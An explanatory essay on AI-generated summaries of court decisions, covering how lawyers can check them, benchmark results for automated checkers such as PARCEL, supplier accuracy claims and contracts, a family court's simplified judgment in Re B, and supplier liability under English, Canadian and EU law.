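For an internal note, a lawyer usually does not need to read every decision in full. The lawyer can find the passage behind each point, read enough around it to see whether the judge is speaking or quoting a party, and check the outcome. The note should say which decisions the lawyer has not read in full. Otherwise a colleague may assume that someone has checked a sentence and copy it into a letter to the client, much as the partner in *Cork* assumed that the quotation was accurate.

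A lawyer needs to read decisions in full before giving advice, because the advice tells someone what to do. The need is strongest when the advice is to drop a claim, as it was for Mrs Dunn. The lawyer doesn't need to read a decision that only repeats a settled point, unless the advice depends on that decision.

The 15 minutes per case is enough for a filing only because the lawyer has already read the three decisions. A lawyer who had not read them and only confirmed the outcome would miss an error like the one in Howe's account of *Anthony*.

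### The decisions nobody opens

The weak point of this budget is the first step. If a wrong summary makes a relevant decision look irrelevant, the lawyer discards it and spends the careful reading on other cases. Skimming ten of the 30 rejected decisions is not a reliable way to catch a single mistake. If only one of the 30 was important, a random ten would include it a third of the time, and a quick skim might still miss its relevance. The sample is better at detecting widespread sorting errors. If two or three of the ten turn out to be relevant, the lawyer should go back through the other 20.

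A summary is more likely to leave out a condition than to mistake a tax case for a tenancy case. A lawyer relying on a summary can therefore discard a decision fairly safely if it concerns a different subject or statute, but discarding one because the claimant lost or the rule seems not to apply is much riskier.

The lawyer can also check the rejected decisions against the ones they read. Judges usually cite the leading cases on a point, so if a rejected decision keeps appearing in the five that the lawyer reads closely, it probably deserves an hour too. This doesn't work for decisions that later courts haven't had time to cite, so it is safer to open recent rulings from the higher courts whatever the summary says.

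## Can another program do the checking?

A second program could compare a lawyer's 40 summaries with the decisions in minutes, including decisions the lawyer would otherwise reject without reading. How much this helps depends on what the program checks. Confirming that a cited case exists, or that a quotation appears in it, mostly requires matching text, while deciding whether a decision supports a statement about it takes judgment.

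### Cases and quotations

A program can confirm that a case exists by looking up its name and citation in a database. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, researchers planted errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and had AI agents look for them using CourtListener, a free American database. All but one of the agents found more than 80% of the invented cases and mismatched names.

Checking was less reliable for real cases that CourtListener lacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as false 66% of the 132 correct citations that a lookup there did not find, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A failed search is therefore a reason to look elsewhere, since the case may still be real.

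Ordinary text search can check a quotation against the decision if it allows for small changes such as square brackets and ellipses. Language models are bad at this. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) changed some of the page numbers cited in passages of legal writing, then gave 14 model configurations each passage and the page it cited. In 92% of the cases where GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were not on that page.

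One such quotation was about reading statements in context, but the page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the quotation, with an explanation that the case "explicitly says" something that was not on the page. About two-thirds of the wrong acceptances came with an explanation of this kind, so a lawyer shouldn't treat a checker's explanation as evidence.

### PARCEL

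Summaries consist mostly of statements without quotation marks, which text search can't check. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether language models can check them, using a set of 3,396 statements called PARCEL.

The statements imitate the one-line descriptions that American lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that a recorded telephone call is sufficient notice)". Demir and Canbaz took 180 descriptions from real briefs as examples of the style. A language model then wrote up to ten true descriptions of each of 85 decisions from 2024 and 2025 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. This produced 849 "supported" statements.

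The model, with the full decision in its prompt, then altered these to make about 1,700 "refuted" statements, which the decision contradicts, and about 850 "not found" statements, which the decision neither supports nor contradicts. The table lists the alterations, with examples based on *Orrin*, and shows how often the seven models tested chose the right label.

| Label | Alteration | What it would look like for *Orrin* | Average accuracy |
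|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Contradict a condition | A telephone call is sufficient notice whether or not the Agency recorded it | 97% |
| Refuted | Reverse the outcome | The tribunal dismissed the appeal | 96% |
| Refuted | Swap in another name or statute from the decision | Mr Hale appealed against the demand | 91% |
| Refuted | Swap the majority and the dissent | Mr Hale, dissenting, held that claimants who have given notice may rely on the Agency's calculations | 86% |
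| Not found | Add a plausible detail | The son moved in during June 2024 | 81% |
| Not found | Report that the court declined to address an argument, when the argument never came up | The tribunal declined to decide whether the demand was out of time | 80% |
| Not found | Add a case that the decision does not cite | The tribunal followed an earlier case about telephone notice | 72% |

The 97% for conditions is less reassuring than it looks, because those statements explicitly contradict the condition, whereas a bad summary usually leaves it out, as the *Hawley* headnote did.

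Each model received the whole decision and one statement, and had to choose a label. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, 81%. But accuracy treats all mistakes alike. If a model labels a refuted statement "not found", the lawyer still gets a warning. The dangerous mistake is to label an unsupported statement "supported", and the false entailment rate measures how often that happens:

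false entailment rate = refuted and not-found statements labelled "supported" ÷ all refuted and not-found statements

Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 3.5% of the refuted and not-found statements combined, and Llama accepted 19.2%. PARCEL has twice as many refuted statements as not-found ones, so the combined rate can hide a weakness on not-found statements. GLM-4.7 had a combined rate of 4.0%, but it accepted 9.6% of the not-found statements and only 1.2% of the refuted ones. Across all seven models, the rates were 15.4% for not-found statements and 4.3% for refuted ones. A model can reject a refuted statement by finding a passage that contradicts it, but to reject a not-found statement it has to establish that no passage in the decision supports it. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well on both, so better models may largely close this gap.

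It did less well on statements about majority and dissent, getting 86% right against 98% for GLM-4.7. These statements are hard because the idea does appear in the decision, and the model has to keep track of which judge is writing, perhaps many pages after the judge's name appears.

Demir and Canbaz also read the 27 statements that at least six of the seven models got wrong. Some of the errors occurred because the models used legal knowledge that was not in the decision. One statement described an appeal as being about leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but that section does cover this offence, so most models accepted the statement. A lawyer would probably find the description harmless. Using outside knowledge is dangerous, however, when a court reads a statute in an unusual way, because a model that has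 learned the usual reading may accept a summary that wrongly attributes that reading to the court.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 statements

Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, of which 50 have no support in the decisions. At PARCEL's average rate for not-found statements, a checker would wrongly accept 15.4% of the 50, or about 8, and flag the other 42. The models also rejected 2.2% of the supported statements, so the checker would wrongly flag about 21 of the remaining 950. The lawyer would get about 63 flags, and two-thirds of them would be correct.

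| | Average of the seven models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported statements missed, out of 50 | 8 | 2 |
| Sound statements wrongly flagged, out of 950 | 21 | 0 to 5 |
| Share of unflagged statements that have no support | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The range is 0 to 5 because the published figure for Gemini 3 Flash, 100% of supported statements accepted, is rounded. Either checker would greatly improve on the original 5%. But if each summary has ten statements, up to 8 of the 100 summaries would still contain an error.

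Flags also become less useful as summaries improve. If only 5 of the 1,000 statements had no support, the average checker would catch about 4 of them and wrongly flag about 22 supported ones, so only one flag in six would be justified. After dismissing 20 false alarms, a lawyer may well dismiss a justified flag too.

These rates may not carry over to real summaries. PARCEL's false statements are deliberate errors generated by a model, and the accidental errors in software-written summaries may be harder or easier to spot. Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, is also the only model that Demir and Canbaz name in their account of building the dataset, so it may have been tested on its own output. They do not report that lawyers checked the labels.

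Results were worse on the brief excerpts in *Who Checks the Citations?*, where the agents had to find the decisions themselves. The agent using GPT-5 found 83% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 41% of all the passages it flagged contained a planted error. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors.

### Using several models

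Demir and Canbaz suggest that several models could vote. In their own data, on 4.65% of the statements, at least four of the seven models were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, that would happen on fewer than 0.2% of the statements. A majority vote would therefore be right about 95% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

Other studies have found the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one short text supported, contradicted or left open another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

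independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation would not raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. The panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On a second set of texts, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

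In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option. The models had to answer from memory, so their errors may have been more alike than those of models given the decision to read.

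A lawyer could instead check any statement that at least one model rejects. All seven models were wrong on only eight of PARCEL's statements, so very few unsupported ones would get through. But if each model wrongly rejects 2.2% of sound statements, the seven could wrongly reject as many as 146 of the 950. Two models are probably a better compromise. They should come from different developers, and neither should be the model that wrote the summary, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more of their errors. It also found more shared errors among the more accurate models, which limits how much a second model can add.

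### Missing exceptions

A summary that leaves out an exception, as in Mrs Dunn's case, can mislead even if every sentence in it passes a check. *ARC* (2025) found that missing facts outnumbered factual errors in generated summaries of Canadian decisions. Omission was also a dominant weakness of the 13 models in *TriBench-Ko*.

The clearest test of whether checkers notice omissions comes from medicine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes on medical consultations, one complete and one with a single error, and tested eight designs of automatic checker on them. The designs gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was something missing. Guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the prompt or combining votes did not make the checkers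 usable.

Checking improved when the program first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 25% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of complete notes. Another detected 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. For a court decision, a program could list the conditions and exceptions and look for each one in the summary.

The program would also have to identify which omissions matter, because a 300-word summary leaves out nearly everything in a 30-page decision. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of medical details, the models' agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18). A different pair of models working from written rules reached 0.66, so lawyers would probably need to write similar rules for each area of law.

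*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead changes a fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. Someone still has to choose which facts to change. In *Orrin*, the program might replace one condition, that the Agency recorded the call, with another. If the probability of the summary barely changes, the summary probably left the condition out.

Human reviewers may not share programs' difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. If lawyers are similar, replacing them with a program would reduce detection most for omissions.

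### Links to paragraphs

Some of this checking becomes quick enough for a lawyer to do if the software links each sentence of a summary to the paragraph it came from. The lawyer can then open that paragraph instead of searching the decision for it.

Programs are not good at confirming that the link leads to the right place. Verma's models caught 93% to 100% of citations to the wrong case, but only 37% to 61% of wrong page numbers in court opinions. Most of the statements with wrong page numbers were still true of the case, so missing a wrong page is less serious than missing a misstated holding. Asking the models to confirm that the page itself supported the statement raised the share of wrong pages caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also made every model reject more of the correct citations.

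The lawyer also needs a strict standard of support. *Where did you get that?* (2025) had human graders count a linked sentence as support if it backed "some or all" of the information in the summary sentence. By that standard, paragraph 3 of *Orrin* supports the statement that claimants can give notice by telephone or text message, because it covers telephone calls. A lawyer should check that the linked paragraph supports every part of the statement, but could still miss an exception later in the decision.

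### Later treatment

Comparing a summary with the decision cannot reveal whether a later court overruled the decision. Lawyers check this with citators, services such as KeyCite and LexisNexis' Shepard's, in which editors label how later decisions treat earlier ones and add warning flags.

Citators make mistakes too. LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) describes Paul Hellyer's study of 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one of three citators had reported that the later decision treated the earlier one negatively. All three reported this for only 53 pairs. The citators may have improved since then, but a lawyer relying heavily on one decision would do well to try a second citator or read the most important later decisions.

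Language models are not yet an obvious replacement. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested four models on 239 of Hellyer's pairs, giving them the passages in which the later decision discussed the earlier one. The most accurate model chose the right broad label 79% of the time and recognised 21 of the 30 decisions that had lost their force. Zhang and colleagues gave models the full text of a decision and asked whether it had overruled a particular earlier case. The correct answer was always yes, but GPT-5 answered no 55 times out of 236. Newer models would probably do better, but both tests supplied the later decision, which a citator has to find first.

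*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool for lawyers who represent people too poor to pay. The tool searches earlier briefs and internal documents, some of which contain alerts about overturned cases, rather than all case law. One reason is that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed, and detecting this automatically is still an unsolved problem. A lawyer without a paid citator has a similar problem, because CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law.

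### What a lawyer can leave to the program

A program can take over looking up citations and comparing quotations, as long as a person checks whatever it can't match. This would shorten the final check before a court filing.

A program that checks whether decisions support the statements in their summaries is most useful when nobody would otherwise check them. Hardly any lawyer would compare all 40 summaries with their decisions before sorting them, so a program that removes most of the unsupported statements is a clear improvement even if it misses a few. For an internal note, a lawyer can also use the program's flags to decide which passages to look up first.

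A checking program can't replace reading the decision before advising a client or citing the case in court. Lawyers read the decision partly to find what the summary left out, which is what checking programs are worst at. A program could have passed Mrs Dunn's summary without flagging anything, and that result might have made her lawyer more confident in telling her to drop the claim.

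## What do publishers, vendors and courts answer for when they supply the summaries?

If Mrs Dunn won £120,000 from her lawyer, he would probably want to recover some of it from whoever supplied the summary. In *Farris* and *Dayal*, the courts dealt only with the lawyers, although both cases involved a commercial tool. A lawyer's chance of passing on a loss depends partly on whether the supplier is a free public database, a company that sells subscriptions or a court.

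### CanLII's summaries

Canada's law societies set up CanLII, a free database of Canadian decisions and legislation, in 2001. Its software comes from Lexum, which it bought in 2018. In 2023, Lexum ran a pilot called CatLII, in which a language model summarised hundreds of leading cases. According to Lexum's *CatLII is Back, Summarizing and Analyzing Case Law*, the company chose judgments of four appeal courts because people could compare the model's summaries with existing human ones.

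Law foundations, which mostly distribute the interest on money that lawyers hold for clients, then paid to extend the summaries across the country, starting with Saskatchewan. Lexum's *New Bilingual AI-Generated Summaries Added to Case Law and Legislation Collections* reports that the company's latest projects added more than 950,000 summaries of decisions and legislation, including 503,595 for federal case law.

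A CanLII summary sets out the facts, procedural history, each side's submissions, issues, outcome and reasons. Giving the submissions their own heading should make readers less likely to mistake a party's argument for the court's view. According to Lexum's *AI-Powered Case Analysis Added on CanLII for All Case Law*, every assertion links to the original text. CanLII labels each summary as AI-generated and lets readers send feedback on it.

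The summaries also affect which decisions people find. Lexum's *From AI Summaries to AI Enrichments* describes two- or three-sentence versions that appear in the search results, where readers decide what to open. CanLII is adding its French summaries to the search index so that a search in French can find a decision that exists only in English. But if the French summary leaves out the point a lawyer is searching for, the decision may still not appear.

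Many of CanLII's readers are not lawyers. The Law Foundation of Ontario's *Leveraging AI for understanding the law* (2026) quotes Brenda Alm, a manager at CanLII, who says that the summaries also have to work for "someone who has never read a judgement before". But the advice on checking is mostly for lawyers. Alm's *Navigating CanLII* (2026), a presentation for the legal profession in Nunavut, advises "legal professionals" to use their best judgment about accuracy. A person without a lawyer can follow a link to one paragraph of a decision but may not realise that the next paragraph changes the answer.

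### The 90% figure

The only published accuracy figure for these summaries seems to be the one in *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands to Alberta* (Sobowale, December 2023), which states that the program "has a 90 percent accuracy rate". The article does not explain who measured the rate, on how many decisions, or what counted as accurate.

The missing definition matters because, if the 90% refers to individual statements, far fewer than 90% of whole summaries may be free of errors. The figure could also be an average rating from readers, which would be even harder to interpret.

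Pierre-Paul Lemyre, a Lexum vice-president, told Sobowale that the software sometimes mixed up or ignored issues in cases that raised several. The Italian researchers later found the same weakness in a different model. Lemyre was too optimistic when he said that hallucinations would not be a problem, because the model used only the text of the case. ChatGPT had the text of the Indian contempt case when it named the lawyers as the people convicted.

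Later figures do not appear to measure whether the summaries are correct. The Action Committee's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence in Common Legal Research Tools*, written for Canada's courts, mentions a test on 500 decisions that editors had tagged. That test seems to have been about assigning subjects and keywords, since tags cannot show whether a summary states the holding correctly. Lexum also publishes a "completion rate" of 99% for federal case law, which is the share of decisions that the software summarised, whether well or badly.

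CanLII has also commissioned research on its users. The Law Society of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Evaluating AI-Generated Summaries on CanLII* (2024) describes a seven-minute survey and 16 longer interviews about how useful the summaries were and how much support they had. In a second study, from December 2025, users said they valued the summaries mainly for deciding whether a document was worth reading. Users are good judges of whether a summary saved them time but not of its accuracy, because those who put a decision aside never compare it with the summary.

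If one summary in ten were still wrong, there would be about 50,000 wrong federal summaries. The real number is probably lower, because Lexum has since moved to a newer model and rewritten its prompts. But the company has not updated its 2023 figure, even though its pilot had existing human summaries for comparison.

Lexum now describes the summaries more modestly than it did in 2023, when its *AI-Powered Summaries for Saskatchewan Case Law Launched in Beta Mode on CanLII* promised readers that they would no longer need to "wade through lengthy documents". By 2026, the company was presenting the summaries as a way to choose which documents to read. The Manitoba law society library's *CanLII Guide 2026* (lawlibrary.ca) similarly recommends them for a quick scan and tells readers to confirm the result in the full decision.

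The British Columbia Court of Appeal has made this a rule for its law clerks, who do research for the judges. Mach (2026) reports in *Canadian Lawyer survey* that the clerks generally may not use generative AI for judicial work. They may use CanLII's summaries to find their way around a case or get a quick idea of its relevance, but they may not cite the summaries. This is essentially the old rule about headnotes, and it has the same gap, because it does not cover relevant cases that a clerk never opens.

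### What the vendors say

Thomson Reuters says in *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* that public AI tools are 60% to 70% accurate in legal research, while tools built on curated legal databases have "95%+ accuracy rates". It cites no test for either figure. It also says that more than 1,200 attorney-editors maintain its content.

Those editors check what goes into the database, not the answers a model writes from it. In 2024, *Hallucination-Free?* found that up to a third of the answers from one of the company's tools were faulty, even though the tool drew on that content. The product has since changed and 95% may be about right today, but a lawyer has no way to tell. Further down the same page, Thomson Reuters tells lawyers they must verify the output.

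LexisNexis relies more on describing its process. The Action Committee reports that the company has legal experts test its Lexis+ AI assistant's responses and links those responses to sources, but the committee took this from the company's own materials and gives no error rates. National Magazine's *Law professor gives Lexis+ AI a failing grade* reports that a professor who tried the product in 2024 found references to legislation that did not exist, serious legal inaccuracies, and "case summaries" that were headnotes copied word for word. The copied headnotes were arguably the safest of these, because an editor had read the decisions.

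Vizlegal, an Irish company, makes the boldest claim. Its *Introducing AI Summaries for Irish Court Judgments* reports "no observed hallucinations or material errors" after hundreds of summaries. The word "observed" matters because the company does not describe anyone systematically comparing the summaries with the judgments. The only evidence it gives from testing is compliments from lawyers, such as "scarily good".

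Even if experts had graded 300 random summaries and found no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1% by the 3/*n* rule. That would mean faulty summaries for about 220 of the nearly 22,000 judgments that Vizlegal offers to summarise. The company also suggests that lawyers share the summaries with clients, who are less able than lawyers to notice a mistake in one that hasn't been checked.

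Some suppliers make errors easier to find instead of promising error-free summaries. LawNet, a Singapore research service, marks terms in a generated summary that do not occur in the judgment and highlights the matching paragraphs. These features would catch many invented names and figures, but not an exception that the summary leaves out.

### What the contracts say

Suppliers are much more cautious in their contracts than in their advertising. In its unusually direct *Generative AI Product Terms*, LexisNexis Risk Solutions does not warrant that generated content is complete, accurate or up to date. It warns that the product may "hallucinate or generate false information", requires users to verify information before using it, and excludes generated content from the warranties and indemnities in the rest of the contract. LexisNexis Risk Solutions sells data for assessing risk. Its terms do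 not cover Lexis+ AI, which a sister business sells under terms that may differ.

A lawyer may need to read several documents to find out which promises apply. Thomson Reuters' *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* define "Output" as anything the AI generates in response to a user's prompt. That definition would cover a summary made on demand but not an editor's headnote for the same case. The general terms, the order form and the terms of outside providers can also apply.

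Terms like those of LexisNexis Risk Solutions leave most of the loss with the lawyer. A wrong summary is not a breach of contract if the supplier never promised accuracy. A lawyer who used the summary without checking it may be in breach instead. Software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees. If Mrs Dunn's lawyer paid £6,000 a year and his contract had such a cap, he could recover at most 5% of the £120,000, even if he proved a breach.

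Mrs Dunn has no contract with the supplier, so she would have to sue it in negligence. That would be hard, because she relied on her lawyer and probably never saw the summary. In England, a lawyer can claim a contribution from the supplier only if the supplier is also liable to the client for the same loss.

### Ways around a disclaimer

Under English law, a business that uses its own standard terms can generally limit its liability to another business only as far as is reasonable (Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977). In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers* (1996), a software error led a council to overestimate its population and set a local tax too low. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The courts held the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance.

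A lawyer could use that case to challenge a low cap, but the supplier would have a good answer. The council could not easily have known that the population figure was wrong, whereas a lawyer can read the decision, and the supplier has told them to. A term that puts the risk on the person who can check most easily seems fairly reasonable. It would seem less reasonable if the lawyer could not have found the error by reading the decision, such as a false statement that no later court had overruled it.

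A firm may do better to sue over the supplier's advertising. If it subscribed because the supplier advertised 95% accuracy, it could sue for misrepresentation. It would have to prove that the figure was false, which is difficult when nobody has defined what it measures. Suppliers therefore have a perverse incentive to keep their accuracy figures vague.

Regulators can deal with this more directly because they can ask for the evidence behind a claim. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission cited testing that found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and barred the company from making such claims without competent evidence. Requiring similar evidence from a legal publisher would at least establish what had been tested.

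Negligence law is less promising for users of a free database. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the UK's highest court accepted that someone who gives careless advice can be liable for purely financial loss if they have assumed responsibility for the advice. The bank in that case still won because it had given its advice "without responsibility". That disclaimer was enough to decide the case, so the judges' statements about liability were arguably obiter (not binding), but later courts adopted them.

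Canadian courts also look at what the supplier undertook to do. In *Deloitte & Touche v Livent* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada limited auditors' liability to losses from reliance that fell within the purpose of their work. If CanLII offers its summaries to help readers choose what to read, a lawyer who puts a decision aside because its summary omits the crucial point would have a stronger claim than one who bases final advice on a summary, because only the first is using the summary for its intended purpose. Even the stronger claim would probably fail, because CanLII charges nothing, labels the summaries and links to the text.

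Linking to the correct information is not always a defence. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, but linked to a page that stated the opposite. A British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and saw no reason why the customer should have known which part of the website to believe. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada was describing its own fares to someone buying a ticket. Still, the reasoning is easier to apply when a layperson reads a case summary than when a lawyer does.

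Consumer law also favours the layperson. In the UK, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and match its description, and the seller cannot exclude those rights. They do not cover lawyers who subscribe for their practice, because they are not consumers, or people who use a free website, because they have not paid. Someone representing themselves who had bought a legal research tool would probably have the best claim, but would still have to prove the loss the error caused.

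### When the court supplies the summary

Courts and tribunals have begun to publish generated summaries themselves. Lexum's *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries* describes a federal tribunal that has added them to more than 528 of its documents, each marked as automatically generated and non-official. Because of this label, a reader who finds a conflict between the summary and the decision knows that the decision prevails.

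An English case shows what can happen without such a label. In May 2026, a family court in the north-west of England gave judgment on how a baby girl, B, came to have a fractured skull. Both parents had learning difficulties, and the mother had a reading age of about 11 and the father about eight. In a note to her judgment in *Re B*, Hesford (2026) explained that she had used the judges' secure version of Microsoft Copilot to produce two simplified versions of the judgment, one in plain prose and one in bullet points. The advocates agreed to this and found the results "immensely useful".

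English judges had already written simple versions of their rulings without mentioning AI. Local Government Lawyer's *Judge writes version of ruling for parents with learning disabilities* reports that in 2025 Judge Jessica Pemberton wrote one to explain an adoption decision to the child's parents. Software makes this quicker, so more families could get a simple version. Legal Futures' *Court simplifies ruling for parents with learning difficulties in AI first* reports that the charity Mencap welcomed the approach because legal jargon can bewilder people with a learning disability.

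The *Re B* summaries get the main result right. The judge found that one of the parents had caused the injury, that she could not tell which, and that nobody had proved it was deliberate. However, the prose version differs from the judgment on several other points.

| Point | Full judgment | Prose summary |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with B | The father's contact is currently suspended | "She has contact with her parents" |
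| Domestic abuse | There is "simply no evidence" to support the allegation | There was not enough evidence to prove serious domestic abuse |
| Whether the injury was deliberate | Not proved on the balance of probabilities | The court "could not be sure" that either parent meant to hurt B |
| Why the care was not good enough | One parent handled B without reasonable care | Something serious happened and nobody properly recognised it or dealt with it |

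The first difference could matter immediately, because the father might conclude that he is allowed to see his daughter. The second leaves both parents under more suspicion than the judge did. The third uses the word "sure", which is the test in English criminal courts, but this was a civil case with a lower standard of proof. The summary explains the right standard further down, but a parent could still think that the judge had strong suspicions. Hesford, however, wrote in one paragraph of the judgment that she was satisfied the injuries were not deliberate.

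The fourth has the right outcome but the wrong reason, as in Howe's account of *Anthony*. The judge criticised the delay in getting medical help but declined to find that either parent had failed to protect B.

Neither the note nor the headings of the summaries state which version prevails if they conflict. The note calls the summaries "additional judgments", while the headings call them summary versions of the full judgment. A court would almost certainly follow the full judgment, because it contains the judge's findings and reasons, which the software only condensed. The UK Supreme Court settles this by stating on its press summaries that they are not part of the reasons and that only the full judgment is authoritative. A family court could add the same notice in simpler words.

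The notice would protect the law better than it would protect the father, who cannot easily read the full judgment to find out where the summary is wrong. His lawyer or intermediary (a specialist who helps him communicate) would have to compare the two, or the judge would have to do so before publishing them. The Transparency Project, a charity that works to make family justice clearer, similarly thinks a judge is a better person to produce such a summary than a reporter or a member of the public, if the judge checks it. Hesford's note does not mention a check, and the contact error suggests that any check was not close.

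A parent misled by a court's summary would be unlikely to get compensation, because English judges are immune from claims for damages over what they do as judges. The parent could ask the judge to correct the summary. If the error had caused the parent to miss the appeal deadline, the court could extend that deadline. Any appeal would be against the court's order, not the wording of the summary.

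### Two European laws

The European Union's AI Act does not class law firms' research tools as high-risk. The entry on courts in Annex III covers only AI intended for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf", or for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A tool that Vizlegal sells to solicitors is therefore outside the high-risk category, even if judges could use it for the same task.

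The category depends on the tool's intended purpose, which the Act defines partly by the supplier's instructions and advertising. If a company markets a summarisation tool to judges for legal research, the tool is probably covered. If a court takes a product made for law firms and gives it to judges for legal research, the court may take on the supplier's duties, because it has changed the product's intended purpose.

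The Act also has an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a preparatory task. A supplier might argue that summaries used to sort decisions are preparatory. That is plausible for a tool that suggests what to read first, but less so if the judge never opens the decisions it ranks low. A simplified version of a finished judgment, like those in *Re B*, would probably be outside the category as well, since the judge has already applied the law. *Re B* itself is unaffected because the Act does not apply to English courts.

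The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Lexum's 90% and Thomson Reuters' 95% figures do not come with an explanation of the method. But this disclosure duty is among those postponed to December 2027, and the Act does not give an injured client a right to damages.

A lighter duty may already apply to public databases in the EU. Since August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest has had to disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Summaries of court decisions could well fall under this rule. CanLII, which is outside the EU, already labels its AI-generated summaries.

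The new Product Liability Directive provides compensation for harm caused by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software and does not let suppliers exclude their liability by contract. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. These rules would help Mrs Dunn, but the directive does not cover her kind of loss.

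The directive does not cover Mrs Dunn's loss. It compensates individuals for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, which explain the rules, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. The builder damaged Mrs Dunn's house, but the summary caused her to lose the chance to sue him, which is a purely financial loss.

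A second obstacle is that the recitals also state that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court applied the older directive to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A supplier could argue that a case summary is also just information. A claimant could answer that the defect is in the software that wrote the summary, and no court seems to have settled this. The question could matter if, for instance, a parent suffered a psychiatric illness after a summary wrongly reported that a court had permanently taken their child away.

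Claimants can still recover financial losses under national contract or negligence law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Should suppliers answer for more?

The best argument for more liability is that a supplier can fix an error once for everybody. If 10,000 lawyers each spend an hour checking the same faulty summary, they use 10,000 hours, while two experts could grade 300 random summaries in 1,200 hours. The supplier also chooses the model, receives the complaints and can spread the cost over all its subscribers. At present it can advertise a high accuracy rate and leave the lawyer to pay when a summary is wrong, so it has less reason to look for errors than it should.

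On the other hand, the supplier does not know what each reader needs. An exception for builders who already knew of a defect is a minor detail to most readers, but it was worth £120,000 to Mrs Dunn. Her lawyer knew her problem and could have read the case in an hour. Lawyers might also check summaries less if suppliers had to pay for such losses.

One summary can reach thousands of readers, so the supplier's potential liability would have no obvious limit. A commercial vendor could buy insurance and raise its prices to cover it. CanLII could not pass the cost on to its readers and might remove the summaries, which would hurt people without lawyers the most. It would probably start with the summaries of decisions that no editor would have summarised.

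On balance, suppliers should answer for what they claim and for errors they know about, but they should not have to pay for every wrong summary. A company that advertises 95% accuracy should publish the test behind that figure, including how many summaries the graders read, what counted as a serious error and which version of the tool wrote the summaries. If it has no test, it should stop advertising the figure. CanLII could test a random sample of its summaries and publish the same details for a small fraction of what it would cost to have people write them all.

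Errors the supplier knows about are also the strongest ground for a negligence claim. If a reader reports that a summary gives the wrong outcome and the supplier leaves it online for six months, the supplier can no longer argue that the lawyer was better placed to discover the error. Correcting the summary doesn't help people who have already read the old version. A paid service usually knows which subscribers opened a summary, so it could write to them. CanLII already emails registered users when a new decision cites a case they follow, and it could use the same system to tell them that a summary has changed.
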